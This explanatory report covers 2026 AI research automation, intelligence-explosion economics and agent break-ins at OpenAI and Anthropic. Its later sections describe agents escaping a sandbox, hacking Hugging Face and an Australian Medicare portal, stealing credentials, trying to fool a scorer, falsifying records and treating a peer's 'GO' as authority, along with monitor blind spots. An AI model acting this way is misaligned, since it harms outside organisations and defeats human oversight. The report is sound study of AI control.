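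AI systems can also do well on an unsolved problem if it comes with a score. The Next Web describes a trial in which Anthropic set nine agents to work on a problem in safety research, how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the training method closed. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. They could try an idea, check its score and try another. Someone still had to decide that the problem was worth solving and that the score was a good measure of progress.

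Many research questions have no such number. Suppose a developer asks agents to find out why a model gives worse answers in long conversations and write a paper about it. The agents might do all the engineering themselves and run hundreds of experiments without a crash. But with no score to show that they were on the wrong track, they might still spend the whole time on an explanation that an experienced researcher would have ruled out on the first day.

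A fair test of open-ended research would use questions from unpublished work, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and would have experts judge the papers. It would also need many papers, because agents that produce an acceptable paper half the time would still have two rejected in a row a quarter of the time.

Choosing research directions and judging results mostly involve problems without a score, so the agents' success in the safety trial is weak evidence that they could lead research.

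### Whether the research has sped up

AI systems could write most of a laboratory's code without making its models improve any faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In September, Anthropic again reported that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration.

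The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. The company also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one indicator in it implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's published models are compatible with a single jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) A lasting acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

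Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use, out of public sight. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI systems would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample is small and the interviewers picked prominent people, so the counts are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

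Outsiders gained some access to the hidden models between August and October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

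METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

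When METR included the models of all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The whole estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, so it would not show whether the models had become better at choosing research directions.

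METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. The 80 per cent estimate helps to explain how Anthropic and METR could describe similar numbers differently. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one, which could be described as either "about twice" or "not yet twice".

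The threshold mattered because Anthropic treated a large acceleration as an early warning of danger. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that the company appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy.

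Employees' estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. There is good reason to discount this figure. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, and it asked for larger samples and more finely graded options. But the figure could be plausible if it applies to only part of the work. If slightly more than half of the work went 12 times faster and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about twice as fast.

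Two years of progress in one is a large change but not an intelligence explosion, which would fit years of progress into months. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration and some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Benchmark trends alone cannot show whether each gain makes the next one easier, because that depends on the returns to research effort.

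Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his summary of METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but development could speed up further by default.

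According to the argument for the singularity, people will lose the ability to judge research because it becomes too fast or too difficult. In this case, the public could not judge the research because a company kept the evidence confidential, and a law could require companies to disclose such evidence.

### Who can stop the agents

At any given time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People cannot watch that many, so software monitors them. Raj reports that every action passes through a monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines what the agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

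People at Anthropic can stop an individual agent, and the company can stop all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their work during 2026 after agents broke into outside systems. But in an ordinary week, a human reviewer sees only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that software flagged as suspicious. She has the authority to intervene, but she cannot use it against misbehaviour that the software fails to flag. Outside evaluators would help, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own staff.

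For now, going back to having humans do the research would mainly slow it down. OpenAI's researchers did most of their own work as recently as January, and the people and skills are still there. A company is unlikely to give up its agents voluntarily, because it would fall behind its competitors if it did so alone.

One small sign of how this could change comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 because researchers asked agents instead, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Its members now work on other improvements, so OpenAI could quickly restart them. In ten years, however, new researchers might never have learned to troubleshoot an experiment, and there might be nobody left to teach them.

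### From AI research to other technology

AI research is unusually easy to automate because it is done largely in code and many experiments produce numerical results within hours. Most other technology depends on slower physical work, so the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI do not necessarily apply to medicine or engineering. Chalmers left open whether a system good at programming would also be good at science.

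Even when a model contributes to such work, it can be hard to tell who led. Suppose biologists have spent several years studying an unusual group of enzymes. They discuss their unpublished results with a model, which suggests how the enzymes work together. The model's developer then announces that AI helped make a discovery.

The announcement could be true, since the model may have added to what the biologists knew. But people had picked these enzymes out of countless others and considered them worth years of work before the model contributed anything. To find out how much the model added, someone would have to compare its output with a dated record of what the biologists had told it, and look for anything important that they had not supplied.

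The same difficulty will affect any attempt to count discoveries by AI. Scientists who discuss unpublished work with a model give it their best ideas along with their questions. If a finding comes from the exchange, an observer who sees only the model's output will credit it with choices that people made.

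## The 2026 model of AI research feeding on itself

By METR's estimate, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before, and AI probably caused most of the increase. Whether a speed-up like this grows or fades depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues examined that question in a paper whose 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They conclude that AI systems may do all AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone.

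### How the workforce grows

In this loop, a larger AI workforce produces better AI systems, which in turn enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In their analysis, the stock of chips therefore stays roughly the same.

The AI workforce could still be enormous. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems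 will cost no more to run than today's systems and that none of OpenAI's capacity goes to customers.

More efficient software enlarges this workforce without any new chips. If engineers halve the computing power a model needs, the company can run twice as many copies. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

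### What r measures

Twenty million researchers would not make progress twenty million times as fast, because many would repeat each other's work and all of them would face harder problems as the easy ones ran out. To weigh these effects, Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, which is easiest to picture as the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) expresses how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) expresses how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g, the pace of progress in proportional terms:

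g = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1, holds steady when r equals 1 and slows when r is below 1.

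The step from A to E is the weakest. It is sound when the software becomes cheaper to run, but software can also become more capable, and then the step depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". A company might gain more from better researchers than this assumption implies, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

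### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not a forecast. Set λ to 1, so that β equals 1/r, and let A equal 1 on the day AI systems take over all the research. The growth rate is then

g = g0 × A^(1−1/r)

where g0 is the growth rate on that day. Because A itself grows at the rate g, the growth rate rises by (1−1/r) × g² per year. It reaches ten times its starting value after 0.9 / ((1−1/r) × g0) years.

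Suppose r is 1.5 and efficiency is initially growing sixfold a year, which makes g0 the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. After about 1.5 years, efficiency has grown a thousandfold and its growth rate has risen tenfold. If efficiency initially grows threefold a year, the same changes take about 2.5 years.

| r | Pace after efficiency has doubled once | Years to a tenfold pace, starting at sixfold growth a year | Years to a tenfold pace, starting at threefold growth a year |
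|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 times the starting pace | never | never |
| 1.0 | unchanged | never | never |
| 1.2 | 1.12 times | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.39 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If r is below 1, progress slows down but does not stop. At r = 0.8, the pace has halved by the time efficiency has grown 16-fold. But if efficiency initially grows at a rate of sixfold a year, it reaches that point in a little more than two years, and growth that fast would already strain the people who have to assess the systems.

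The values in the paper come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates of r, based on historical data on three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages across the subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that the pace rises tenfold within about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

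Solving the equation exactly with the same inputs gives about 15 months, so the published figure is slightly conservative. The λ of 1.40 is odd, because a value above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gives 1 as the upper limit, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same gives a wait of about 21 months, so the conclusion changes little. But the higher value suggests that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from something else, probably growth in computing power.

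### Diminishing returns and the evidence for r

Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find, which corresponds to a β above zero in the growth equation. His objection rests on evidence of the kind that Nicholas Bloom and other economists published in 2020. Progress can still accelerate if the workforce grows quickly enough, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who later co-authored the September paper, had already argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

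The outcome therefore depends on the size of r, and the estimates of r are imprecise. The 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress fades.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This count is misleading if much of the progress came from a neighbouring field whose workforce grew at a different rate. Suppose the number of people publishing in one subfield doubled while the number of engineers building its software tools increased tenfold. Measured labour would then increase little compared with progress, and the estimate of r would be too high.

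The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some improvements work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind current language models. Crediting them entirely to research will overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, and including these would raise r.

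Economists have mostly tested equations of this type on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls the explosion "a question of parameters", which is fair, but nobody has measured the parameters well. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want companies and researchers to run experiments.

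### Whether computing power would hold the loop back

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. Extra researchers can replace some of that computing power if they design better experiments or learn more from small ones. Otherwise, millions of automated researchers will be waiting for the same chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, so a company short of one can use more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and buses. A company with nine buses gains little from a tenth driver.

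In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find with each advance that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies' spending shows how far they switched from staff to computing power. The baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, so the two inputs were good substitutes.

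Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ again, this time counting how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run each company could conduct, because small experiments may reveal little about the largest models. The estimate was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

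The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, and the data are poor. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

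In the middle case, σ equals 1 and each input always counts for a fixed share of the result. If computing power counts for two thirds, labour counts for one third, and r has to exceed 3 for progress to speed up. Ho and Whitfill consider roughly this case. Dividing their central estimates by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is below 1, so progress does not speed up.

A shortage of computing power might also start to limit progress only after a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson discusses a standard formula in which computing power and research labour are mild complements. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would improve software about 30 times as fast as now, so a year of today's progress would take about twelve days. The formula rules out endless acceleration, but this speed-up would still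 be an intelligence explosion by the definition Chan and colleagues use.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on another method, in which models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research well but biology less, because feedback in biology comes from slow and expensive experiments. It would suit much of public administration badly, since it may take an appeal years later to show that an office wrongly refused a benefit, and many people never appeal.

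An acceleration could therefore be real but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that produce economic value. Only the first group feeds back into AI research, so it could improve quickly while the rest improved slowly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover something that improves the other capabilities too, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

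Even in AI research, some tasks will be harder to automate than others. Suppose two necessary parts of a training process each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, which end when the parts that AI cannot improve take up most of the computing power.

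In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can speed up at most tenfold, but if that tenth shrinks by half every year, the limit doubles every year. An explosion is therefore possible in theory, but nobody has data on which AI research tasks will resist automation or how quickly the human share would shrink.

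The last such task may well be judging which research is worth doing, a skill researchers call taste. Human leadership would then be the bottleneck.

### Training runs and generation time

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and researchers cannot study a model that does not exist yet. Chan and colleagues mention that engineers can work around this by continuing to improve a finished model or by making training more efficient so that it takes less time. It is unclear how much either would help.

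Ord's analysis centres on this delay. He uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the loop takes. The growth equation leaves it out because it treats progress as continuous, as though every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. One strange result is that, in the worked example with r at 1.5 and a sixfold start, efficiency becomes infinite about two months after the pace has risen tenfold.

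Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time if every generation takes at least some minimum time. Only a limited number of generations fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, however large. To reach infinity, generations must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. They double the chips' speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, until the speed is infinite after four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten generations without limit.

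He finds a different course more plausible. Progress starts at a human pace, then accelerates as AI shortens each generation. Once the generations can't get any shorter, progress continues at a high but steady rate, then levels off as it nears some limit on what AI systems can do.

The lack of a singularity is not very reassuring. If each generation took a month and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers. His result counts against Bostrom's hyperbolic curve, but not against the possibility of making a year's progress in five weeks.

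Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out an explosion, because returns that look strong this year may weaken next year, or the reverse. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would be much easier to measure than intelligence.

### Whether the loop could sustain itself in 2026

The estimates of r describe what would happen after AI systems had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues looked at 2026, when AI did only some of it, and asked whether the feedback was already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Such an acceleration requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

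- the return to research effort, which is r with computing power included in the effort
- the amount by which research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
- the amount by which capabilities rise when algorithms become more efficient

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. From these values they calculated that the feedback sustains itself if each extra index point makes research about 15 per cent more productive.

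The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain was probably smaller. Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

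But an average would not show a late rise in the gain per point. If the first eight points had each added 4 per cent and the last eight 15 per cent, the total would still be about fourfold, and the feedback would have reached the threshold by the end. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing.

The threshold could also be wrong. The paper assumes that efficiency triples each year, but it also lists an estimate of tenfold growth. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent calculated from the engineers' estimates. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

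The result is decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by the summer of 2026, and weak evidence about the following years. Chan and colleagues cite it when they write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than their long author lists might suggest, because few people study this question and they often work together. Parker Whitfill co-wrote both estimates discussed above and the Cunningham paper, and Davidson has written or co-written most of the case for an explosion.

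### From speed to lost control

None of these equations has a term for who chooses the research directions or who can stop the work, so Chan and colleagues need separate arguments to connect speed with loss of control.

One of them concerns society's defences. AI may help people design dangerous viruses and the vaccines against them equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to make and administer each dose of vaccine. In such cases, faster AI progress would help the attacker more. In computer security, attackers and defenders might keep pace with each other because the attacks and most of the repairs are software.

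Oversight inside the companies could also fail. Developers could ask AI systems to supervise the research that people no longer follow, but nobody yet knows how to make such supervision reliable, and recent generations of models have been harder to oversee. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A misaligned system that helped to build its successor could pass its aims on, for instance by slipping suitable examples into the training data. If reviewers need two months to find such a flaw, they find it before the next model inherits it when a new generation appears every three months, but six more generations may have inherited it when one appears every nine days.

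The last argument is about some people gaining power over others by keeping control of the technology while everyone else loses it. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform the others. At ten times today's pace, a company's six-month lead over its rivals would equal a five-year lead today. A state with such a lead might gain a decisive military advantage, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

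Chan and colleagues give several reasons why things might go better. AI systems may become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they become superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might quickly match the leader's capabilities.

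The possibility of a narrow explosion matters most for public administration. If AI systems improved rapidly only on problems with checkable answers, a benefit office might notice little for years, but the officials who regulate AI developers would face the change at once, with the staff and powers they already had.

People could still physically stop the loop, since it would run in data centres that belong to a few companies. People outside those companies can also limit its growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would slow an acceleration that needed more chips, but they would do much less to slow one driven by software alone, which could run on the chips already installed.

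Because progress during an explosion would outrun normal lawmaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance. They set three priorities:

- Find out how far AI research automation has gone, through mandatory reports and auditors who work inside the companies. Figures on how developers divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour would also improve the estimates of r.
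- Develop ways to steer and slow an explosion, such as safety conditions for continued development, a speed limit on capability growth, the option to shut down particular experiments, and international agreements with the tools to verify them.
- Prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans, AI systems that obey the law, and the means for citizens and other branches of government to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

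They warn that governments could abuse some of these powers. For example, a badly designed speed limit could let a government slow every company except one it favoured.

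## The 2026 agent break-ins and the training pauses that followed

People could stop AI research by switching off the data centres it runs in, but they would first have to notice that something had gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found out nine days after the attack began, when it was already over. The company shut down the model mainly responsible, and by the end of September it had twice paused training of its latest models. These events are evidence on whether people can recover control of AI agents after losing it.

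### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

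The first signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier, in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. OpenAI later acknowledged that the staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared internal service, the company took it offline and began repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt their message board.

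That repair lasted about a day. Staff had closed the gaps they knew about, but the managers leading the response did not yet understand that the agents were working together to find new ones.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff connected it with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

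The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Outside investigators could not establish why the runs ended, but OpenAI's staff did not stop the attack. When staff did stop agents, those agents were already inside OpenAI's own network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster there.

### What the agents were after

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published an investigation it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

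METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer did not check that record, so the information they attacked another company to get could not have raised their scores.

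People had set the task, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In line with Omohundro's argument, the agents collected credentials and computing power to get a test result. OpenAI also found that a training run behind the research model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. The company had less control over what the agents learned in training than over the instructions it gave them.

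Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left the message board instead of joining in. Another paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but continued when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused treated this as permission, although the second agent had no more authority than it did.

Investigators could reconstruct all this because the agents left so many written records, including the reasoning that models produce before they act. There was far too much for people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

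The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Three researchers spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it, and twice invited the team back to fill gaps. American politicians were less satisfied. A letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, and one from the Office of Rep. Casar criticises the company for not releasing the agents' logs.

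### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for other incidents. One it found involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia, an agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare and other benefits, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

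Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 18 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | by 12 August | up to 55 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | at least 29 days |
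| Agency staff notice the email | 11 September | about 36 hours |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 days |
| OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 6 October | 17 days |

OpenAI first told the government about the break-in 84 days after it happened, 26 days before the hearing. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and one of its officials planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise it without mutual agreement.

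Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing and called the response "not good enough", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

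That admission matters more for public administration than the length of the delay. The government had not given the agent any role in running Medicare. But Services Australia did not know for almost three months that the agent had broken into its systems, and it learned this only from the company that owned the agent. Until then, it had formal but not effective control of the portal.

Staff took the portal offline the same day they confirmed the problem. This was easy because the portal only published statistics. If the agent had got into a system that pays for medical treatment, switching off that system would have stopped the payments too.

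OpenAI responded faster to a later break-in, telling the government of New South Wales about it within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Finding the older cases is slow and expensive. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

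### What the companies stopped

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July staff found another version still running and shut it down. The company had ended all training and use of the model itself, and of any models derived from it, on 25 July.

The August pause was broader. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, models attempt tasks and receive rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The largest run started on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

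On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

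In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

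Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

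OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Whether people recovered control

A hopeful reading of the events is that people can regain control of AI agents after losing it. Staff noticed the problem, shut down the model and repaired the systems. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. It also improved its procedures. In June the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

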